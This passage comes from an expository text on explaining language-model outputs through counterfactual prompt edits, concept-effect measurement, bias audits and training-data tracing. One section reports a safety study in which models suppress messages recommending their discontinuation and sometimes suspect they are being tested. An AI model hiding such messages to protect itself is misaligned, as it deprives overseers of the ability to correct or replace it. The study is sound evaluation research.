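A search that accepts any different output explains why the model gave its answer rather than anything else. A contrastive search chooses a specific alternative output, called the foil, in advance and accepts only edits that produce it, so the same answer can have a different explanation for each foil. Ross and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "the drawer" when asked "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?" Deleting "not" explains why the model didn't answer "on the bed", while changing "clean" to "dirty" explains why it didn't answer "in the laundry hamper".

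A chatbot's reply doesn't come from a list of labels, so the investigator has to specify the foil in another way. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, do this with a scoring function *g*, which measures whatever difference between two replies the user cares about. With *y* as the reply to the original prompt *x* and *y*′ as the reply to the edited prompt *x*′, the problem becomes

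$$\min_{x'} \; d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x,y,y') \ge \delta$$

CELL blanks out pieces of the prompt, has a separate model fill the gaps, and measures the distance from the original prompt by the number of pieces replaced. One scoring function estimates how strongly the new reply contradicts the old one, and another estimates how much less helpful it is. The threshold δ sets how large the difference between the replies must be. In one example, Llama 3.1 gave an informative answer when the prompt asked about the "most important" part of its job instead of the "worst" part. The foil is broader here than in the pillow case example, because many different replies would contradict the original one.

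### Counterfactuals for prompts

Goethals and colleagues set out four obstacles to using counterfactuals with generated text. Earlier methods require the output to be a single number or label, so Goethals and colleagues run each reply through a classifier that detects one characteristic, such as toxicity, and treat the language model and the classifier as one system. If the classifier makes mistakes, the explanation may reflect those mistakes.

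The second obstacle is that earlier methods mostly treat the input as an unordered set of features, although the order and grammar of a prompt matter. The investigator has to decide whether to remove words, sentences or entire documents. The third obstacle is deciding what to put in place of the removed pieces. Goethals and colleagues use underscores, which signal to the model that something is missing. The fourth is that the model's replies vary randomly. They handle this by combining the results of several replies into one score and setting a threshold for it. For toxicity, the score is the share of toxic replies, and for sentiment, it is the average sentiment of the replies.

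A prompt-counterfactual explanation is then an irreducible set of pieces whose masking brings the score down to the threshold. The search has four steps:

1. Run the original prompt several times, and continue only if its score is above the threshold.
2. Mask each piece separately and record the new score. Any piece that brings the score down far enough is an explanation.
3. Combine the remaining pieces into pairs, then larger sets. Among sets of the same size, start with the pieces that lowered the score most in step 2.
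4. When a set works, discard every larger set that contains it.

The search stops after five explanations or 60 seconds. Goethals and colleagues tested it on two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and OLMo 2 with 1 billion. They ran each version of a prompt 10 times, or 100 times for toxicity.

In the first case study, OLMo and Llama continued news headlines into stories, and a classifier labelled the stories left, centre or right. The aim was to find words that, when masked, reduced the number of right-leaning stories to 5 in 10 or fewer. For the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", 8 in 10 stories from each model leaned right before masking. With OLMo, masking "Trump", "Democrat" or "accusation" reduced this to 0. With Llama, masking "RFK" reduced it to 3, and so did masking "accusation" and "after" together.

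Goethals and colleagues then took the 20 words that appeared most often in explanations relative to their frequency in the headlines, and selected 100 new headlines containing many of them. OLMo's stories were right-leaning 49.8% of the time for these headlines and 38.3% of the time for 100 random ones. When they replaced the 20 words with synonyms, the rate fell to 31.4%. The explanations therefore helped to predict and change what the model did with new headlines. But the selected headlines may also have differed in topic from the random ones, since the words included "Netanyahu" and "lawsuit", and the study did not test the effect of replacing other words with synonyms.

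The toxicity study began with 1,000 prompts, most of which never produced a toxic reply. The worst prompt for Llama, an unfinished sentence about a "band of merry Trump-", did so in 27 of 100 runs, compared with 3 of 100 for OLMo. Goethals and colleagues searched for maskings that left at most 5 toxic replies in 100. They also had GPT-4o-mini write new prompts around five random words. OLMo's replies were toxic 3.0% of the time when the words came from explanations, and 2.3% when they came from anywhere in the worst prompts. Goethals and colleagues suggest that explanations could therefore help people who test models for harmful behaviour. But results varied so much between prompts that, with 100 prompts of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, so a gap of 0.7 points is no evidence of an advantage.

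In the third study, the models continued long story prompts, and the search masked whole sentences to bring the average negative sentiment down to zero. One prompt, an argument about dog ownership, scored 0.96 with Llama, and masking two sentences that called interference with dog owners immoral brought the score to 0. Unlike the headline study, this one included a comparison with random sentences. Across all the prompts tested, paraphrasing the sentences named in explanations lowered the average from 0.39 to 0.28, while paraphrasing the same number of random sentences lowered it to 0.31. About a third of the time, the random sentence was also in an explanation, which would narrow the gap. Still, most of the reduction came from paraphrasing itself.

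### What a search costs

A 50-word prompt has 50 ways to mask one word and 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 ways to mask two. Sampling 30 replies to each version takes 38,250 queries, plus 30 for the original prompt. Including the 19,600 ways to mask three words would add 588,000 queries.

Goethals and colleagues reduce the number of word sets to test by skipping larger sets that contain a word that already changes the output when masked alone. If 5 of the 50 words do, only 990 pairs remain. They also suggest working from large pieces to small ones. Suppose the prompt has five sentences of ten words each. Masking each sentence, then every word and pair of words in the sentence that matters most, takes 5 + 10 + 45 = 60 versions, or 1,800 queries at 30 per version. This method misses any pair of words in different sentences.

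The simpler of Luss and colleagues' two algorithms is greedy. It tries every single replacement, keeps the best one, and then tries adding each of the others to it. Reaching two replacements takes 50 + 49 = 99 versions. Like leave-one-out, it can go wrong when either of two phrases is enough to produce the behaviour, because replacing only one of them doesn't change the behaviour, so the first step can miss both. Their other algorithm works within a fixed budget of queries. It starts with many edited prompts and gradually concentrates on those with the best scores. As published, it draws only one reply per edited prompt, which saves queries but makes it easy to mistake random variation for an effect of the edit.

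The model can also propose the edit itself, as in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026). Running the model on the edited input then shows whether the output changes.

These shortcuts make it harder to know what a failed search means. For one headline about Netanyahu's government and Al Jazeera, all 10 of Llama's stories were right-leaning, and the search found no explanation. Goethals and colleagues note that such a failure can be informative, because the model may lean that way whatever the prompt contains. But the search would also fail if it ran out of its 60 seconds before trying the right set of words.

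### Whether the change explains the output

A search that tries many edits will find some that seem to work by chance. For the headline "Fed holds rates steady as inflation casts doubt on future cuts", 7 of Llama's 10 stories were right-leaning. Masking "Fed" reduced that to 5, so the search returned it as an explanation. If the true rate was 70% and masking made no difference, a masked version would produce 5 or fewer right-leaning stories about 15% of the time. The headline has 11 words, so one or two should pass by chance. Masking "cuts" reduced the count to 1, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

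More replies reduce false positives, and so does a stricter threshold. Suppose a behaviour occurs half the time and no edit to a 50-word prompt has any effect. With 30 replies per version, about 100 of the 1,275 ways to mask one or two words will still show a fall of 20 percentage points or more. A fall of 50 points, the minimum that Karvonen and colleagues require, would appear in fewer than one such search in ten. The largest fall in a long search also probably overestimates the edit's effect, so the investigator should run the original prompt and that edit again and judge only the new replies. The first pass can then use few replies.

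There may be many valid edits, even when every effect is real. When OLMo continued "Tesla to lay off more than 10% of workforce, report says", 8 of 10 stories were right-leaning. Masking "to", "off", "more" or "workforce" reduced this to 0, and masking "lay" reduced it to 1. In the toxicity study, the search on Llama reached its limit of five explanations for every prompt, so there may have been many more. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with people's edits to the same 76 film reviews. Both sets of edits changed the classifier's label, but MiCE altered only 30% of the words that the people had altered.

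A single valid edit shows that the output depended on what was changed, given the rest of the prompt, but it doesn't show that the rest was irrelevant. For Wachter and colleagues' law school network, for example, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which revealed that the predictions depended on race. Those for white students left race unchanged, so a white student who saw only their own explanation might have concluded that race played no part.

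The obvious remedy is to report several edits, along with the rate each one produces. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026), which deals with decisions such as loan refusals, searches for a varied set of valid alternatives. Fixing the foil also narrows the choice of edits. But if several edits lead to the same foil, all of them are true explanations, and the choice between them depends only on the purpose of the question.

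An edit may also change more than the investigator intended. Masking "to" or "off" has an oddly large effect on the politics of a story about Tesla. Perhaps the blanks matter more than the missing words, because they make the prompt look less like a headline and more like an exercise. The five explanations would then share a cause that is missing from all of them. Blanks can't be the only cause, since some headlines still led to right-leaning stories whichever single word was masked. An investigator could test whether the blanks matter by inserting underscores without removing a word, or by replacing "to lay off" with "will lay off".

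Fluent edits can have the same problem. In one of Ross and colleagues' examples, a classifier predicted that Ann and her children would travel to Linda's home "by train". MiCE changed the answer to "on foot" by replacing "the train station" in Linda's letter with "your home on foot", and "town" with "house". This edit both removes the train and adds the target answer, so we can't tell which of these changed the output. Undoing the changes one at a time would show whether the edit is irreducible. Ross and colleagues say they couldn't guarantee this because their search was too computationally demanding.

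Splitting an edit into smaller ones stops helping once the edit is a single word, because one word can have several meanings. In the request for a horrible story about a dog, "horrible" could mean frightening or badly written, and deleting the word removes both meanings. To separate them, an investigator would have to replace "horrible" with "frightening", then with "badly written", and compare the stories.

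## Varying one factor across many prompts

Each edit described so far explains one model's replies to one prompt. Renaming `max` and `min` removed Gemma's error from a single script, but that doesn't show how often such names cause Gemma to make errors in other code. To measure this, an investigator makes the same kind of change in many prompts, keeps everything else in each prompt fixed, and averages the results.

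Suppose someone suspects that the phrase "keep it short" makes a chatbot leave out safety warnings. They ask four questions with and without the phrase and sample 30 replies to each version. In this invented example, the shares of replies that lack a warning are:

| Question about | Without the phrase | With the phrase | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain cleaner | 10% | 50% | +40 |
| Roof repairs | 20% | 60% | +40 |
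| Deep-frying a turkey | 0% | 30% | +30 |
| Combining two medicines | 40% | 30% | −10 |

The average effect is (40 + 40 + 30 − 10) / 4 = 25 percentage points. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define this quantity for concepts, which are properties of a text that many different wordings can express, such as a complaint about the service. Let *x*<sub>i</sub> be a text in which the concept has its old value, *x*<sub>i</sub>′ the same text with the new value, and *f* the model's output. The individual causal concept effect is the difference between the two outputs, and the causal concept effect is its average over *n* texts:

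$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[f(x_i') - f(x_i)\bigr]$$

The four effects in the table vary so much that their average has a standard error of about 12 points. Sampling more replies to the same questions would hardly reduce that error, because most of the variation comes from the choice of questions, so the investigator needs more questions.

These experiments also need pairs of prompts that differ only in the factor being tested, such as the phrase "keep it short". Comparing users who happened to write the phrase with users who didn't would be easier, but the two groups may ask about different things, and researchers would then mistake the effects of those differences for effects of the phrase.

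### Tests borrowed from software engineering

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) turned such comparisons into a systematic procedure called CheckList. It borrows from software engineering, where testers often check a program's outputs without reading its code. The tester lists the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation, and writes up to three types of test for each. The failure rates below are for Google's commercial sentiment classifier in late 2019.

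| Type of test | Expected result | Example | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | The model gets a simple case right | "I thought I would dislike that plane, but I didn't" is positive or neutral | 90.4% |
| Invariance | An irrelevant change leaves the output the same | Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | A relevant change doesn't move the output the wrong way | Adding "You are lame" doesn't make a tweet more positive | 34.6% |

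Testers can produce many cases from one template by filling its gaps from word lists. Invariance and directional tests only compare two outputs, so a tester can run them on any collection of real messages without knowing the correct answers. In a user study, practitioners who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't.

The classifiers that Ribeiro and colleagues tested return a label or score for each text. A chatbot's replies vary from run to run, so an invariance test has to compare how often a behaviour occurs with each version of the prompt.

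### Reviews that people rewrote by hand

One line of code can swap "Cuba" for "Canada", but changing only what a restaurant review says about the food requires a writer, so Abraham and colleagues hired crowd workers. Given "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", a worker might write "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The workers expanded 2,299 real reviews into 15,089 texts by changing what each review said about food, service, ambiance or noise. Five people then gave each text an overall rating from one to five stars.

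With these pairs, Abraham and colleagues could measure the average effect of each concept both on the people's ratings and on a model's predictions. The model was BERT, an early language model from Google, which they had trained to predict the stars. Changing a concept from negative to positive had these average effects:

| Concept | People's ratings (stars) | BERT's predictions (stars) |
|---|---|---|
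| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned, and both rank the concepts in the same order. But service moved BERT's predictions almost 50% more than it moved people's ratings. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed that the model overweighted service.

The dataset's main purpose was to test explanation methods. Each method had to estimate how BERT's output would change if a concept changed, and Abraham and colleagues compared the estimate with BERT's actual output on the human rewrite. Most methods, including some with access to BERT's weights, did worse than a simple baseline, which picked another real review with the desired combination of concepts and used BERT's output on that. But the baseline was given the change to estimate and used predicted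 labels for all four concepts, an advantage that several other methods lacked.

### Letting a model write the counterfactuals

Paying people to rewrite thousands of texts is expensive, so in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to change one concept in a review and keep the others fixed. They also developed a cheaper method, matching, which uses an existing review in place of a rewrite. They trained a small model to give each review a representation close to those of ChatGPT's rewrites of it and far from those of rewrites that changed the wrong concept. Among the real reviews in which the concept has the new value, the model then picks the one with the most similar representation.

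Gat and colleagues used the human rewrites to determine the correct effects. The table gives the average error over five models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 2. An error of 0 would be perfect. The last column shows the error when they averaged the effect over ten rewrites or matches per review.

| Source of the comparison text | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human rewrites | 0.28 | 0.24 |
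| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Learned matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Abraham and colleagues' baseline | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting was much more accurate than matching, though matching can be up to 1,000 times faster. The best rewriter was a small model, but training it required the human rewrites, an expense Gat and colleagues were trying to avoid.

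They also prove that approximate counterfactuals rank concepts correctly by their average effects, whereas a method that relies only on observed correlations can get the order wrong. The proof assumes that the model's average output is the same on the approximate counterfactuals as it would be if the concept had really changed. This assumption would fail if a rewriter made every review more enthusiastic while improving the service it described.

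An investigator must also decide what "everything else" includes. If an edit changes a patient's age from 30 to 80, the medical history could stay the same or change too. Keeping it fixed measures the direct effect of the stated age, while letting it change adds the indirect effect of the illnesses that tend to come with age. Gat and colleagues use a diagram of what causes what, supplied by the investigator, to tell ChatGPT which concepts to hold fixed. *LIBERTy* (2026), a more recent benchmark, cites a growing need for datasets that can test estimates of both kinds of effect.

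### Changing the name on a job application

Economists have long sent employers pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) repeated this experiment with 14 language models. It used about 6,000 real job postings, with four pairs of fictitious candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview.

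This gave 24,024 pairs per model. When both candidates in a pair get the same answer, the pair contributes nothing to the gap between the groups. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, treated the two candidates differently in 1,396 pairs. It chose only the White-named candidate in *b* = 953 of them and only the Black-named candidate in *c* = 443. The average effect of the name is therefore

$$\frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{953-443}{24{,}024} \approx 2.12 \text{ percentage points}$$

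If names made no difference on average, *b* and *c* should be about equal. McNemar's test checks this with the statistic

$$\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{509^2}{1{,}396} \approx 186$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. McNemar's test treats the pairs as independent, but four pairs share each posting, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole postings. This gave a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

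None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and these differences remained significant after a correction for testing 14 models. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how companies shape models' behaviour after the initial training on text could explain the reversal. Their experiment doesn't test this, and only one of the 14 models dates from 2023. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* observes that a paired design can't reveal why a model responded to the change.

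An audit can also find no significant difference. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) presented medical cases to 17 models in 24 configurations, varying the patient's race and sex. They made 1,386 comparisons with a White male patient. About 69 of these would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests, and no difference remained significant.

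Any differences in pain ratings were smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. For opioid prescriptions, the first of the two studies could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points, so the lack of a detected difference does not prove that none exists. The choice of model and settings had a far larger effect. Depending on the configuration, the White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

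Other medical audits did find differences. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 sociodemographic versions. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. The two audits varied different characteristics and asked for different decisions, so their results don't contradict each other.

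### When models act against their users' intentions

Researchers have built scenarios in which models do things their operators would object to, such as deleting messages that recommend shutting the model down. A single scenario doesn't show whether, for example, the model was protecting itself or had misunderstood its instructions. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, varied 12 features of such scenarios to test which ones affect the behaviour.

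Järviniemi and colleagues call six of the features strategic because they change whether acting against the user would serve a goal the model might have. Examples are a threat to replace the model, a conflict between its assigned goal and the company's, and a sign that humans will review its actions. The six non-strategic features include the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour. The researchers admit that this division is a judgment call.

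Järviniemi and colleagues tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. In one, the model chooses which Slack messages a chief executive should see, and one message recommends discontinuing the model. Another model, GPT-5, judged from a written description whether the message had been suppressed. The researchers drew the value of each feature at random for every run, rather than constructing pairs, and collected 628,653 runs. Because the draws were independent, runs with and without a threat were alike on average in every other feature.

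They analysed the runs with logistic regression. If *p* is the probability of the unsanctioned behaviour and *F*<sub>1</sub> to *F*<sub>12</sub> are the features, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

The ratio *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds, and each *c* is the amount a feature raises or lowers the logarithm of the odds. The Bayesian analysis starts from broad assumptions about these numbers, updates them with the data, and reports a 95% interval for each. When it combines several models and workplaces, each pair of model and workplace has its own starting level *b*, but all pairs share the same effects *c*.

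A rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about 5.2, while a rise from 50% to 54%, also 4 points, multiplies them by about 1.2. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports that giving the model an explicit goal and creating a goal conflict each changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. That factor applies to the rate only when the behaviour is rare, because multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises a rate of 2% to about 3% but a rate of 50% only to 60%.

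Instructions not to act against people's wishes and to consult humans when unsure also had large effects. Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything had little effect, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as some evidence against the idea that models choose actions mainly for their consequences. They add that the scenarios often mentioned this factor only briefly but discussed goal conflicts over several paragraphs.

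Järviniemi and colleagues used a Shapley value to divide the regression's explanatory power between the two groups of features. The strategic features accounted for slightly more than half of it, with a range of 30% to 70% for most models. UK AISI acknowledges that a different choice of features could have produced a different split.

The first versions of the scenarios produced almost no unsanctioned behaviour, so Järviniemi and colleagues modified them until some appeared. But if someone adjusts a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves and then removes the threat, the rate of misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat was irrelevant, because they tuned everything else to work with the threat in place. The researchers reduced this problem by trying out each modification on randomly chosen models and combinations of features. The scenarios still don't represent ordinary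 use, since the researchers designed them to provoke the behaviour.

### Using language models to find tendencies

Investigators can only vary factors they have thought of, but language models can suggest others and write the test prompts. CheckList used a language model to propose words for its templates, and newer tools use one to simulate an entire workplace. Järviniemi and colleagues expect such simulations to take much less work than hand-built scenarios, but to be less structured and possibly of lower quality.

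A language model can also describe how two other models differ, such as versions of the same model before and after additional training. Here the prompts stay fixed and the model varies. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) sends 1,000 real user prompts to both models. For each prompt, a third model lists differences between the two replies. A program groups similar differences, and a model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "the first model apologises more often". The evaluation uses 500 other prompts.

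New prompts are necessary because a description can fit the replies it came from but not others. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares two models, A and B. It gives about 20 pairs of their replies to a third model, which writes a hypothesis about how A and B differ. A fourth model reads the hypothesis and a new reply, without being told which model wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the reply fits the hypothesis's description of A rather than B.

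The test measures the AUC, the probability that a random reply from the first model scores higher than a random reply from the second. Suppose two replies from the first model score 80 and 60, and two from the second score 70 and 20. The first model's reply scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. Repeating the test with prompts on other topics shows whether the difference is general.

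A high AUC doesn't prove that the hypothesis is right, because the judge may recognise a model's replies by something else, such as their length. Giving the judge an unrelated hypothesis would show how well it does without the one being tested. Even a correct hypothesis only describes how the models differ. Finding out what in the prompt triggers the behaviour still requires changing the prompt.

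### What an average can hide

Effects in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest racial gap in Gao and colleagues' audit, 3.01 points in favour of Black names, but it treated the two candidates differently in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of them. These figures imply that it favoured the Black-named candidate in about 2,180 pairs and the White-named one in about 1,460. CheckList would count all 3,643 pairs as failures of an invariance test, whereas the average reflects only the difference between those two counts.

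Some of those reversals may have happened even if the names had stayed the same. Gao and colleagues used a setting that makes a model always pick its most probable token, and treated the answers as deterministic. But Young and Matthews cite studies in which models changed their answers even under such settings. One study they cite, which used ordinary random sampling, found that a clinical AI system changed its action in 8.7% of repeated runs of the same prompt. Running each application twice with the same name would show how many reversals to expect from repetition alone.

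Model families can also react in opposite ways to the same change. In Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios, adding irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's. It had almost no effect on Google's models and mixed effects on OpenAI's, so an average over all 23 models would describe none of these families well.

A single scenario can also produce most of an average effect. More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, but much of this came from a scenario in which a user asks an email assistant to object to a purchase of computer chips. When there was a goal conflict, recent Claude models often failed to send the email. Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models were often asking the user for clarification, which may be a reasonable response to a tense situation. Without this scenario and three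 other ambiguous ones, the effects of goals and goal conflict were much smaller for the more capable half of the models.

Averages also hide interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. In the cleaning-product example, "keep it short" raised the omission rate by 10 points on its own and by 80 points alongside "I do this for a living". If half of the prompts contain the second phrase, the average effect is 45 points. If one in ten does, it is 17 points. The average changes with the mix of prompts, even though the model behaves the same way in both cases. Järviniemi and colleagues' regression leaves out interactions. They briefly checked whether an action's usefulness mattered more when certain other features were present and found nothing significant, but didn't examine interactions further.

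The wording used to represent a factor also matters. A prompt can state that a patient is Black or suggest it with a name, and training may have made a model careful only about the explicit statement. Young and Matthews therefore tested both. On their own cases they used two names per group, because a single name would not let them separate the effect of "Greg" from the effect of being White. They cite a study by Tonneau and colleagues of 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group led to different conclusions about the size and even the direction of bias. They also cite an audit in which asking for ratings instead of rankings changed the results about as much as the applicant's demographic group did.

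A model may behave differently because it recognises a test. Järviniemi and colleagues searched the written reasoning of some models for signs that they suspected one. Claude Opus 4.5 stated or considered that the situation might be artificial in 30% of the 6,794 transcripts they checked. Goal conflicts and threats made such remarks somewhat more common in the Claude 4.5 models, so if a model behaves differently after a threat is added, this could be partly because the threat made the test more obvious. The data were too weak to show whether suspicion changed what the models did. For many other models, the researchers couldn't count such remarks because they had no access to the full reasoning.

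## Explaining an output by examples

Changing a prompt shows which part of it affected the reply. An investigator can also explain a reply by showing an example and letting the reader compare. The example can be any of four things, and each answers a different question:

| The example | A case | What it takes to find one |
|---|---|---|
| A similar input that the model treated the same way | Gemma also got the range of `randomNum` wrong when the parameters were `upper` and `lower` | Queries |
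| A similar input that the model treated differently | Gemma mostly avoided the error when they were `multiplier` and `offset` | Queries |
| A passage in the prompt or in retrieved documents that the answer rests on | A shop's chatbot gives customers 30 days to return goods, as the returns policy in its prompt does | Queries and sight of the passage |
| A training document that resembles the output or influenced it | OLMo, an open model, wrote a sentence about Seattle's Space Needle whose words also appear on a web page in its training data | The training data |

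Training documents can provide evidence about how the model came to behave as it does, which no experiment on the prompt can show. For instance, renaming the parameters did not show whether `max` and `min` had their effect because of code in Gemma's training data.

### Similar cases

To find similar cases, an investigator collects a pool of real prompts, runs each one several times, and records how often the behaviour occurs. The investigator then uses a similarity measure, such as the closeness of two prompts' embeddings, to find the nearest prompt that shows the behaviour and the nearest one that doesn't, which researchers call the nearest unlike neighbour. The term is older than language models. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey, cites a 1995 paper by Dasarathy with the term in its title.

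A nearest unlike neighbour serves the same purpose as a counterfactual, but it is an existing text rather than an edited one. It reads naturally, but it usually differs from the original in several ways. Suppose a chatbot omits the safety warning for a drain cleaner but includes it for an oven cleaner. The reason could be the product, the length of the question or a phrase such as "keep it short". In Gat and colleagues' study of restaurant reviews, comparisons with similar real reviews were much less accurate than comparisons with ChatGPT's rewrites.

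The investigator also chooses the similarity measure. Two prompts can have nearly the same embedding and still differ in the one respect that affects the model's output. Similar cases are a good source of hypotheses, which the investigator can test by editing one difference at a time.

The nearest case may also be atypical. A prototype is a typical member of a group, such as the most typical of the prompts that lead a chatbot to omit warnings. It shows what the behaviour usually looks like but not its limits. Some methods compromise between the two. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) explains an image classifier's predictions with neighbours that are farther from the image than the nearest ones, but closer to the prototype of the predicted class.

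### Passages that an answer rests on

Many chatbots search a set of documents before they answer and cite what they find. A cited passage can agree with the answer without being the reason for it, because the model may have taken the same fact from its training or from another document. One test is to delete the passage and see whether the answer changes. But the answer may stay the same even if the model normally uses the passage, because the model may also have learned the fact in training.

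Changing the passage avoids this problem. If the investigator changes 30 days to 45 in the shop's returns policy and the chatbot's answer changes to 45, the answer depends on the policy. If the answer is still 30, the number came from somewhere else. A reader who only checks the citation learns whether the source supports the answer, and knowing this may not change what people do. In *PaperTrail* (2026), displaying the evidence for each claim lowered trust but had no significant effect on reliance.

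### Finding a reply's words in the training data

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches all of a model's training data for the wording of a reply. The researchers built it for OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. The largest model's data contains 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. The search doesn't use the model's weights, so it would work for any model whose training data the investigator has. Many developers keep that data private, so outsiders can't use the method on their models.

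OLMoTrace works in five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the reply that appears word for word in the training data. Leave out stretches that run past the end of a sentence or line, cut a word in two, or lie inside a longer match.
2. Multiply together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch. The product is small when the stretch is long or its words are rare. Keep the stretches with the smallest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply.
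3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge stretches that overlap, and merge excerpts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search score that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. The query is the user's prompt together with the whole reply.

On 98 conversations, with replies averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds. This speed depends on an index that lists every position in the training text, sorted in dictionary order by the words that follow it. Halving the list about 42 times is enough to find one place among 4.6 trillion. For each position in the reply, the program looks up the text from there to the end of the reply. The training text almost never contains that whole passage, but one of the two entries on either side of where it would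 fall in the list shares the longest possible opening with it, so a single lookup finds the longest match from that position.

For a reply that said "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", OLMoTrace displayed web pages containing the same words, and a reader could follow the address to judge the source. It matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", from a story in the style of Tolkien, to fan fiction about hobbits. OLMo's solution to a competition problem included the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and OLMoTrace matched that line to data from a late stage of training.

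Matching exact words misses a source that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this by renaming identifiers in code. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than the paper's own method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranks. Each renamed identifier breaks a long match into short ones that many files share. OLMoTrace did better than the paper's method on 7-token snippets, which seldom contain a renamed identifier.

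A match may also cover the less important part of a reply. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the same search to OLMo's moral judgments in several languages. Little of the model's text matched the training data, and most of the matches were in the reasoning around the verdict.

### What a match leaves open

A match shows that the words were in the model's training data, but not that they caused the output. Liu and colleagues say that users should not interpret the documents as causes of the reply, or even as evidence for it. For example, a model would write the line about choosing 4 things from 10 whether it had memorised the line or learned the formula from other problems.

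Models can also reproduce text that was not in their training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) removed passages from the training data and found that a model trained on the rest still completed some of them word for word. One was a list of American presidents with their years in office, and another was an index that ran through the alphabet. Both follow patterns that a model could learn from other texts.

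Ranking documents by their words also doesn't take into account how the model produced its answer. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) uses one such method, BM25, as a baseline because it doesn't need access to a model. If two models trained on the same data gave the same answer, one from memory and the other by a lucky guess, BM25 would return the same documents for both.

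### Removing documents and retraining

To test whether a training document mattered, an investigator can remove it, train the model again and compare the outputs. This is leave-one-out with documents in place of phrases, and it takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) tested 50 of the 1,024 text sequences used to train GPT-2 small. Because training involves chance, it repeated the test with 50 random seeds. Each seed required one model trained on all the data and 50 models each trained with one sequence missing, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs.

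Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, remove many examples at once. They draw random subsets *S*<sub>1</sub> to *S*<sub>m</sub> of the training set, train a model on each, and record its output *f*(*x*; *S*<sub>i</sub>) on one fixed input *x*. They then fit a linear function that predicts this output from the list of examples in the subset. Let *z*<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if subset *i* contains example *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The weights *w* minimise

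$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Bigl[w_0+\sum_j w_j z_{ij}-f(x;S_i)\Bigr]^2+\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

The last term pushes the weights of unimportant examples to zero. The method resembles LIME, with training examples in place of words and a full training run in place of each query. It treats the model and the training process as a black box, since it uses only the choice of training data and the model's resulting output.

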